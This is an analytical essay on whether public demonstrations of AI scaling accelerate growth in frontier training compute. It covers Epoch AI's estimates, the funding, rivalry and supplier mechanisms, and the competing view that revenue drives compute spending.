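# Does visible growth in AI training compute make that growth faster?

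## What frontier training compute is and what a feedback would mean

Frontier training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train the largest AI models of a given time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimated from models released up to May 2024 that this compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest training run grows several hundredfold in four years.

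One explanation, the feedback view, is that this growth speeds itself up. The public, investors and rival firms see what a larger model can do, or how much others are spending, and they put in more money, so the next models are larger still. One main rival explanation is that AI companies spend in line with their revenue and would do so even if nobody were watching. The other is that cost and the supply of chips, power and buildings determine how fast compute grows, so enthusiasm can't speed it up much. The strong form of the feedback view has no single author. Different writers hold different parts of it, so any full statement of it is partly a reconstruction.

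### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in a training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Chip speed is a rate, measured in operations per second and written FLOP/s. The abbreviations look alike, and people often mix them up.

Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development, when people design, train and refine it, and deployment, when people use it. Running a trained model is called inference. A single chatbot answer takes very little compute, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes a great deal, and none of that counts as training compute. So a company can double its computing power without enlarging its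 biggest training run.

Developers want larger runs because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size rise. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same percentage of the error that training can still remove. According to Epoch AI, larger scale accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. The error in a scaling law is typically the error in predicting the next piece of text, so the law doesn't predict revenue, or even usefulness. But it gives a developer some idea of what a run will achieve before paying for it. This is a large part of why the feedback view is plausible. If the returns to compute were erratic, one successful large model would be weak evidence about the next.

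### How outsiders estimate it

Some developers publish their training compute. When they don't, outsiders work it out, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

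In an example from Epoch AI, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, run for two months at 30% utilization. Two months is about 5 million seconds, so the total is 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5,000,000, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To match that in two months, a developer would need around thirteen times as many chips.

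The other method counts operations directly. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available, because it doesn't require guessing utilization. Epoch used it to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

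Developers often disclose neither the hardware nor the size of the model. In some of these cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When it checked the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute while answering, so a high score may not reflect a large training run. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives no compute figure for several models, including o1, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

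Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% intervals of 3x, 10x and 31x in either direction. Its documentation lists GPT-4 as an example of the widest, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited beyond early 2025. In a July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary, the largest known run is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but a larger run at a company that discloses nothing would be missing.

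If compute grows 4.5x a year, a threefold error in a compute estimate equals about nine months of growth, and a tenfold error about eighteen. Random errors of that size mostly cancel in a trend fitted to dozens of models, but an error that drifts over time biases the trend. As algorithms improve, newer models score higher for the same compute, so estimates from test scores will tend to overstate the compute of newer models and make growth look faster than it is. Epoch AI gave this as its reason for not imputing a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. This bias is a bigger problem for detecting an acceleration than the wide error bars on GPT-4.

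### The trend and its parts

The "four- to fivefold" figure summarizes several fitted growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models of all sizes grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, those among the ten largest at their release, it grew 5.3x a year over the whole period but about 4.2x a year after a slowdown around 2018. For the largest language models, it has grown about 5x a year since mid-2020, with a 90% interval from 3.1x to 7.3x.

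GPT-3 and GPT-4 provide a simple check on these numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4, and growth of 5x a year gives 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives training compute growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, a rise of about 10,000-fold. That rate is an average over the whole period, so it is weak evidence of growth in the latest year. In an undated talk, a speaker from Epoch AI said growth was "probably not at 5x anymore".

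Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into the factors of the hardware formula.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | Money, as far as supply allows |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | The developer's choice, up to a limit |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | New generations of chips |
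| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x | All of the above |

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to about 3.6x a year rather than 4.17x, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three factors for every model. For the models with all three, their product grew 4.27x a year. Utilization also seems to have risen, by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had usable figures, and Epoch AI left it out. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the remaining quarter.

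A decision to invest affects these factors at very different speeds. It affects the number of chips most directly. A developer can rent a modest cluster within days and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, though the largest data centers take around two years to build.

A developer can increase training compute without buying more chips by training for longer. But chips and algorithms improve during the run, so a shorter run that starts later can overtake a long one. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier language models will reach this limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). After that, keeping training compute growing at the old rate would require the number of chips to grow about 2.6x a year instead of 1.7x.

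A single buyer can do little to raise speed per chip. More money gets a developer the newest chips sooner, but the next generation arrives when its designers and manufacturers have it ready. According to the dashboard, price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. It barely changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Utilization depends mostly on engineering. It can't pass 100%, so from today's 30–50% it can double or triple at most.

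The formula leaves out the share of a developer's compute stock (all the AI computing power it owns or rents) that goes into its largest run, which the developer can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a developer may already have the chips for a much bigger run. The share can also fall. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, at a time when OpenAI's total computing power was growing about fourfold a year.

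### What the growth costs

Training compute is spending multiplied by price-performance, so its growth can also be expressed in dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used this relation to estimate unpublished costs. With the dashboard's figures, dividing compute growth of 5x a year by price-performance growth of 1.49x gives spending growth of about 3.4x, close to the dashboard's 3.5x for training costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth of 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval: 2.0x to 2.9x). That figure is for amortized cost, which charges a training run only for the part of the chips' working life that it uses up. The two figures cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap, but spending is no easier to estimate than compute.

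The feedback view is about spending. Cheaper chips raise training compute even if budgets stay flat, so dollar cost is a better sign than compute of willingness to spend, the most that a developer will pay for one run. If demonstrations work as the feedback view claims, their effect should appear first in spending.

In public debate, people often use capital expenditure (capex), the money that firms spend on lasting assets such as chips and data centers, as a stand-in for training compute, though it is a different and much larger number. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capex of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. But those assets also serve chatbot users, cloud customers and the systems that choose which ads people see. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier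 developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A jump in capex is therefore weak evidence of a jump in training compute.

Developers' spending on compute is a closer measure, though it still combines training with inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing of its publications, reports that as of November 2026, spending on compute and infrastructure was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

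### What counts as a demonstration

In the feedback view, a demonstration is a public event that shows rising compute use. A published trend, a model's results, and an announced cluster or budget all count, though they are quite different kinds of event.

OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" was an early example of a published trend, and Epoch AI's dashboard is a current one. Their readers are mostly researchers, forecasters, policy staff and analysts. They learn how fast the field as a whole has been scaling, which gives a company some idea of what it would take to keep up, but they don't learn whether the spending paid off. A published trend might influence the growth it measures, since Epoch AI recommends its 4–5x figure as a baseline for expectations, and anyone who plans a budget around that baseline helps make it come true. How often this happens is unknown.

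A model's results reach far more people than a trend line does, and they give direct evidence of what compute can do. That evidence is ambiguous, though, because the developer may not say how much compute it used, and investors then have to judge whether the results came from scale, better data or better algorithms. Epoch AI credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022, with setting off the boom in AI investment, and Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023. But ChatGPT also brought in paying customers, and that revenue alone might explain much of the spending that followed.

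A larger model doesn't automatically encourage companies to build a still larger one, because its results can disappoint. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, many people found it underwhelming, and it seemed to confirm a growing doubt inside AI companies about scaling.

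An announced cluster or budget comes before any results. Its main audience is rivals, investors, chip suppliers and power companies, who learn from it how much a company intends to spend. OpenAI, for instance, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Announcing a data center costs much less than building one, so people discount announcements. Epoch AI notes that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Plans also change. In an earlier article, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030, while the November 2026 dashboard projects that it will have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

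### From a demonstration to a larger training run

For any of these events to speed up frontier training compute, a whole chain of causes has to hold:

demonstration → changed beliefs → more money → more chips → larger training runs

Each step in this chain can fail. A demonstration changes beliefs only if people learn something new from it, and a rival lab with its own scaling laws may learn little from a public trend line. The people who change their minds also need to control money. Impressed chatbot users affect training budgets only through their subscriptions, and that effect belongs to the revenue explanation rather than the feedback view.

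The money then has to buy more chips rather than just push up prices. In 2026, when supply was tight, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30%, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a boom like that, some of the extra money goes to paying more for the same chips. Once a developer has the chips, it has to use them for a bigger training run rather than for inference or many small experiments.

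The chain becomes a loop only if outsiders can also see the larger run. The leading developers now disclose very little, which is a problem for the feedback view. Impressive models and data centers too big to hide could still keep the loop going, but outsiders would then be reacting to a rough impression of scale rather than a known amount of training compute.

The feedback view claims that compute would have grown more slowly if earlier growth hadn't been visible, so an unbroken chain of events isn't enough to support it. If a company watches a rival's launch and then orders chips it was going to order anyway, the launch had no effect on the order.

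### A step, a steady rate or a rising one

"Demonstrations increase compute" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. A demonstration might raise the level of compute once, after which growth continues at its old rate. Demonstrations might instead sustain the growth rate (the yearly multiple) when it would otherwise have fallen. Or they might keep raising the growth rate, which is the only one of the three that is acceleration. The invented figures below show the difference, starting from 1 unit of compute.

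| Case | Yearly multiples | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, no feedback | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| One-time doubling in year 1 | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Growth that fades without demonstrations | 4, 3, 2, 1.5 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| The same growth, sustained by demonstrations | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Growth that demonstrations accelerate | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 20 | 120 | 840 |

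If feedback only sustains growth that would otherwise have faded, training compute follows the same path as it would under steady growth with no feedback, so the two can't be distinguished from compute data alone. Evidence for a sustaining effect has to come from elsewhere, such as what firms did after a particular demonstration, or good reasons to think that growth would have faded. A sustaining effect still counts as a feedback because compute grows faster than it otherwise would, even though the growth rate never rises.

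A one-time doubling causes a different problem. The multiple goes from 4 to 8, and someone who looks only at the years around the jump may well report an acceleration, although the later years show that it was a step.

Acceleration shows up in the data, but slowly. After two years, compute in the accelerating case is 25% higher than under steady growth. After four years it is 3.3 times as high, which is about the margin of error Epoch AI allows for a single model's estimate in its most reliable grade. A trend fitted to many models can detect a smaller difference if enough of them have usable estimates, but many of the largest models since early 2025 do not.

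## The view that visible scaling speeds up the trend

Visible growth in training compute could raise spending in four ways. It could show funders that larger models are better, and it could make rivals fear falling behind. It could lead chip makers, power companies and lenders to plan for the same growth, which would help bring it about. And it could let a developer that has shown progress raise money on better terms. Several writers have argued for one or two of these, mostly after the release of GPT-3 in 2020.

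### Funders learn what compute buys

A developer has to pay for a training run before it knows how good the model will be. If nobody has tried a run of that size, the money may be wasted, and a cautious funder will wait for someone else to go first. Once someone publishes the result of such a run, others can invest at lower risk.

Scaling laws are a good example of such a result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their prediction error, or loss. For runs that use their compute efficiently, they found roughly this relationship:

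loss = (2.7 × 10^28 ÷ training compute in FLOP)^0.05

A funder mostly needs the exponent, because the constant depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no meaning of its own. Because 10^0.05 is about 1.12, a run with ten times the compute should have about 11% lower loss, and a run with a hundred times the compute about 21% lower. Returns diminish quickly, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, or between eight and nine years of growth at 5x a year.

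To use the law, a developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses and extends the curve to predict the loss of a large model it is thinking of building. The small runs cost little compared with the large one.

Two other results in the 2020 paper made it useful to competitors. One was that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much data. The other was that a model's shape has only a slight effect on loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varies 40-fold. So a competitor could expect similar returns without knowing the details of OpenAI's designs.

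*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported that the power law held for another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure. GPT-3 could also do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. This probably mattered more to funders than the power law did, because Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether lower loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks.

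There is some direct evidence that GPT-3 changed minds about scaling. The essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that he had thought the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its performance still followed the curve. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where one participant said that the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several other participants expected that growth to continue for models much larger than GPT-3.

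A rival's success can persuade a funder to pay for a larger training run, but this kind of learning raises spending only once. In an invented example, a run costs $100 million and will earn $300 million if scaling keeps working, and nothing otherwise. A funder who gives this a 25% chance expects to lose $25 million and declines. If a rival's success raises the funder's estimate to 60%, with the cost and possible earnings unchanged, the funder expects to gain $80 million and pays. A second success might raise the estimate to 80%, but it wouldn't change the decision because the funder was already willing to pay for this run.

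Learning from successful runs can keep speeding up the trend only if each success makes a still larger run look like a reasonable bet and the returns to that larger run are uncertain. Both conditions held for some years after 2020. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because beyond that point their formula for how loss falls with compute predicts a lower loss than their formula for data allows. GPT-3 used about a third of that amount. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used more than 20 times that amount, so whoever paid for GPT-4 couldn't rely on the 2020 formulas, and people learned something new from its success.

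How much a lab learns from someone else's run also depends on what it already knows. The machine learning researcher Andy Jones published a post about GPT-3, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, in July 2020. One commenter argued that GPT-3 shouldn't have surprised Google much, since Google had invented the transformer (the design behind GPT-3) and had already seen the commotion over GPT-2. Gwern replied that Google had the hardware, the money and the people, but that its leading researchers didn't believe in scaling. If he was right, they needed convincing more than information, and a working model is more convincing than a formula. In his essay, Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote of the atomic bomb that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer".

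### Rivals fear falling behind

A rival's lead can raise spending even when nobody learns anything new about the returns to compute. If customers prefer the best model, a developer that stops improving its models will lose customers to its rivals. Developers can also see much of what their rivals are doing. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of power. They suggest that policymakers use public information about compute to estimate what a developer can build, and a competitor can do the same.

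Whether a firm should respond by spending more depends on how much there is to win. In an invented example, two firms compete for a market worth $16 billion, and each gets a share equal to its share of their combined spending on training. A firm that spends $3 billion against a rival's $1 billion gets three-quarters of the market, or $12 billion, for a profit of $9 billion. The table shows the firm's profit for other combinations of spending, in billions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing always makes zero profit.

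| Rival spends | Firm spends 1 | Firm spends 2 | Firm spends 3 | Firm spends 4 | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 16 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |

If the rival's run grows from $1 billion to $4 billion, the firm's best reply grows from $3 billion to $4 billion. The rival faces the same incentives, so each has a reason to respond to a larger run by enlarging its own. They stop when both spend $4 billion, because neither would then gain by changing its budget. Each now makes $4 billion, instead of the $7 billion each would have made if both had stayed at $1 billion.

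Past that point, the best reply shrinks. Against a rival that spends $9 billion, the firm should go back to $3 billion, and against one that spends $16 billion, it should give up. In this example, a firm should respond to growth in a rival's run with a larger run of its own only while the rival is spending less than a quarter of what the market is worth. Above a quarter, it should cut back as the rival spends more, and it should quit once the rival spends as much as the whole market is worth.

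A firm with higher costs has to quit earlier. If it pays twice as much as its rival for the same compute, it should quit when the rival spends $8 billion. A smaller market has a similar effect. If this one were worth only $4 billion, the firm should quit when its rival spends $4 billion on a run, which it should otherwise match. Jones raised the possibility that competition would shrink the market. Trained models have no patent-like protection, so if many companies build similar ones, profits fall toward zero and a $1 billion run stops making sense. He doubted this would matter much while AI still had so many human-run systems to replace.

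This effect supports the feedback view only to the extent that it comes from seeing what the rival does. Suppose the rival spends $4 billion but the firm believes the rival is spending only $1 billion. The firm then spends $3 billion rather than $4 billion, so seeing the rival's true budget would add $1 billion to the firm's spending. Announcements can also backfire. If the rival announces a $9 billion run and the firm believes it, the firm spends $3 billion, the same as it would against a $1 billion run.

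The race in this example also ends once both firms spend $4 billion. After that, their spending rises only if the market's value does. If that value doubles, so does each firm's best budget. Rivalry alone therefore makes spending grow as fast as firms expect the market to grow. Demonstrations would speed up that growth only if they made firms expect the market to grow faster and faster. In practice, data centers take a long time to build, so firms might spend years catching up with the budgets that rivalry justifies, which would look like rapid growth until they caught up.

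Executives also may not reason like the firms in the table. In the discussion of Jones's post, one commenter thought any technology executive would ask why a competitor had something their own company lacked. Another replied that carmakers could have asked the same about electric cars at any time in the previous 15 years, but had been slow to switch.

### Suppliers plan for the same growth

Developers that want to spend more can still only buy the chips that exist. Jones estimated that GPT-3's training took about $5 million worth of chips, or 1% of what Nvidia then sold to data centers in a quarter. If several companies had each tried a run 100 times larger, they could have used up the supply, and he thought manufacturers would struggle to increase production within months. Growth therefore depends on decisions suppliers made well in advance.

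Each of these suppliers depends on the others. A chip factory is a bad investment if nobody builds data centers for the chips. A data center needs power, and a power company won't add capacity for a customer that may be gone in five years. Lenders want to know that developers will still be buying when the loan is due. If all of them expect compute to grow fourfold a year, they build for it, which makes that growth possible. They hold back if they expect a slump, and then developers who wanted to expand can't.

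A published trend could help speed up compute growth even if nobody learned anything about AI from it, because everyone could plan around the same number. This is the most plausible way for a trend line to affect the growth it measures without the added effect of an impressive model.

The usual precedent is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some historians and sociologists of technology regard it as partly self-fulfilling. On this account, chip companies came to treat the forecast as a schedule. A company that expected its competitors to double the density of their chips within two years budgeted to do the same, and equipment makers and customers timed their own products to match. The industry has an organization, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, whose job the magazine Asterisk describes as predicting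 and planning progress in chip manufacturing.

Moore's law is a poor precedent for accelerating growth in training compute because its growth rate was steady, not rising. A chip company that tried to double the density of its chips every year would have found that the equipment wasn't ready and that its customers hadn't planned for the new chips. Similarly, if suppliers build for growth of four- to fivefold a year, a developer that wants eightfold growth will have trouble finding the chips. A shared forecast can keep growth from slowing, but it hinders acceleration unless the forecast growth rate keeps rising.

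Moore's law and the growth in training compute also differ in cost. For decades, each step of Moore's law made transistors cheaper, so customers got more for the same money. Training compute grows mostly because developers spend more. By Epoch AI's figures, they must spend more than three times as much each year to keep to the trend. As the sums grow, suppliers will find it increasingly hard to believe that the trend will continue, and if they stop believing it, their expectations can no longer help sustain it.

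Even for chips, shared expectations had a limited effect. Asterisk magazine reported that the density of the best chips was still growing, but that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011 and had since risen. Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors at the lowest price, so by that standard the law stalled more than a decade ago, even though the whole industry had an interest in keeping it going.

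Suppliers may not need a public trend. Nvidia can see its own order book, and a power company knows which developers have asked for a connection. A signed contract is better evidence of future demand than an outside estimate of how much compute a developer used last year. The trend is probably most useful to those further from the developers, such as a lender or a company that makes parts for chip-making equipment.

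### Progress makes money cheaper

Among named authors, Gwern states the loop most directly, and his version is financial. *The Scaling Hypothesis* contrasts OpenAI with DeepMind, which could rely on Google's money. OpenAI had no such owner, so it had to show results and raise funds. Gwern describes a "virtuous cycle" in which scaled-up models gain powerful capabilities, the capabilities attract funding, and the funding pays for more compute. By his account, this is why OpenAI, which had been a nonprofit funded by donations, set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment.

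Suppose that investors value a startup at $4 billion before it raises $1 billion by selling new shares. The new investors own 20% of a company now worth $5 billion. The startup then trains an impressive model, and investors raise their valuation to $16 billion. It can now raise $4 billion by selling another 20%, enough to pay for a training run four times as expensive. If lenders also become more confident, it can borrow at lower interest rates.

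The financial mechanism can sustain the trend only if the developer's valuation grows about as fast as the cost of training, more than tripling every year. To speed the trend up, the valuation has to grow even faster. A valuation is a guess about future profits, and investors will eventually want to see some of those profits. Once the developer has substantial sales, it becomes harder to separate this mechanism from the rival explanation that revenue drives spending.

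Cheaper capital also matters much more to some developers than to others. In 2020, Jones put the combined research and capital budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft at very roughly $100 billion a year. A $1 billion training run would have been about 1% of that, so these companies could have paid for one without raising money from investors. A successful demonstration of scaling might therefore have helped OpenAI raise money, but it could affect Google only by showing it what scaling can do or by prompting it to compete.

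A developer that depends on investors has a reason to show them demonstrations. In June 2020, OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other companies' software use the model. A commenter on Jones's post wondered whether this was an "investor demo", meant to help OpenAI raise the $10 billion it would need to keep up with Google. The commenter was speculating, and also suggested that OpenAI might simply have thought it was a cool thing to do. If developers do choose their demonstrations to attract investors, investors should give less weight to what they see.

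The loop can also run in reverse, when a disappointing model lowers a developer's valuation and so shrinks its next budget. Events unrelated to AI can have the same effect. In 2022, Gwern warned in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that venture capital was drying up in a wider downturn, and he congratulated Anthropic, among others, on having already raised money. He still expected any delay to be temporary, since hardware would keep improving in the meantime and developers could catch up later.

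### What the advocates claimed

Jones made the boldest forecast, writing in July 2020 that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. He thought GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, and he estimated that it had cost only about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. In his view, the large technology companies could easily afford a far bigger run, and their executives only had to take language models seriously.

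Nine months later, no company had announced anything close. Jones called his post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger runs, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than he expected. He also concluded that his reaction to GPT-3 had been unusual, since he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything afterward to work on AI safety.

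Gwern at first thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would start an arms race over enormous models. In October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper came out, he noted that no other model had come near it or even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's earlier Turing-NLG. By 2022, he reported that several organizations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain, then Google's two main AI labs, had made scaling a priority. He expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary expense. In 2025, he added the note "Roughly, yes" to the passage where he had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, although he has credited ChatGPT, not GPT-3, with the "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies.

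These two records suggest that if GPT-3 caused others to scale up, it did so slowly. The companies Jones named had the money in 2020, and the results were public, yet he saw no project 100 times larger within nine months. The delay makes the effect harder to establish, because hardware improved in the meantime and the labs ran their own experiments, which might have led them to scale up anyway. The delay is also hard to reconcile with a loop that keeps speeding up growth, unless later demonstrations led others to scale up much sooner than GPT-3 did.

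*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a post that is otherwise skeptical of scaling, comes closest to making a claim about published trends. It argues that OpenAI's clear account of scaling gave researchers "a justification" for investing more in compute, and describes a widespread worry among AI safety researchers that an arms race would follow. But OpenAI's account covered how performance improves with compute, which a chart of compute growth doesn't show, and GPT-3's results supported it.

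Asterisk suggests that popular products might attract more investment and push compute above its trend. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the researcher Tom Davidson allows that spending could grow faster if important actors "wake up" to what AI could do, and more slowly once budgets or chips run short.

These writers attribute faster growth in training compute to a capable model, a popular product or the prospect of large economic gains. None of them claims that a published trend has this effect by itself. The trend alone could affect growth only if suppliers planned around it, and that would tend to hold growth at the published rate.

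## The view that revenue drives compute, not display

On this view, developers buy compute because customers pay for what it produces, or because they expect customers to. A developer with paying customers can buy more chips without impressing investors or alarming rivals. Model launches, cluster announcements and trend charts are by-products of spending on compute.

The chain of causes is shorter than in the feedback view, and it also forms a loop:

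better models → more sales → more compute → better models

The revenue loop depends on paying users, not on the audience that the feedback view requires. A company that sold its models through confidential contracts and published nothing could keep the loop going for years. A lab that impressed the public with a free model might attract investors, but it would have no revenue loop until it started charging.

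This explanation is also partly a reconstruction. Epoch AI writes that rapid revenue growth, and the funding that comes with it, lets Anthropic and OpenAI secure more of the world's compute, but it doesn't claim that publicity has no effect.

The first link in the loop, from better models to more sales, holds only if customers care about the improvement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use coding agents. One wants short pieces of code to be correct, and since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a cheap model will eventually serve almost as well as the best one. The other wants to delegate longer and longer tasks and keeps benefiting from larger models. The revenue loop depends on customers like the second engineer, especially as cheaper open models often catch up in less than a year.

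Anthropic's sales give some evidence that customers respond to quality. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that third-quarter sales are seasonally weak.

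### How strong the revenue loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models several feedback loops in AI progress, including economic ones. More capable AI raises economic output, and higher output pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable. Output here can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think the loop is obviously already at work within companies, since a growing company can afford more chips without much effect on chip prices.

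They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. They also assume that a company adds compute in proportion to its revenue, so if 1% more training compute brings in 0.8% more revenue, the loop through training compute has a strength of 0.8. Growth then slows, and after a tenfold increase in compute, a doubling takes almost 60% longer. At a strength of 1.2, the loop would speed up growth on its own, and a doubling would take 37% less time after the same increase.

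Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops aren't yet strong enough to accelerate AI progress by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. But their calculation covers only the loop in which AI helps researchers improve algorithms. They roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines test results, raises research productivity by 9%. Sustaining an acceleration through this loop would require 15%. They leave the strength of the economic loops to future work, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

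In their figures, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the index, so the revenue loop would have a strength above 1 if 15 points multiplied revenue by more than ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, and the company's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Taken at face value, these numbers put the loop's strength just above 1.

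It shouldn't be accepted as it stands, because it attributes the whole rise in revenue to better models. Some of the rise came from customers who were slow to adopt AI, and some was probably taken from rivals, which can't happen to every developer at once. Cunningham and colleagues put typical revenue growth among AI labs at about threefold a year, which would fall well short. Anthropic's spending on compute also rose only about fourfold while its revenue rose 14-fold, whereas the model assumes that compute grows in proportion to revenue.

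If the revenue loop had a strength above 1, frontier training compute would accelerate even without demonstrations. A rising growth rate would therefore not by itself confirm the feedback view.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must release before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so its figures are less reliable. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. The figures for OpenAI's spending on compute come from press reports for 2025 and from the testimony of its president, Greg Brockman, for 2026.

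| Company and period | Revenue | Spending on compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $16 billion | 0.82 | Leaked accounts; press reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Not published | $50 billion (planned) | – | President's testimony |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 0.50 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.4 | Prospectus, by subtraction |
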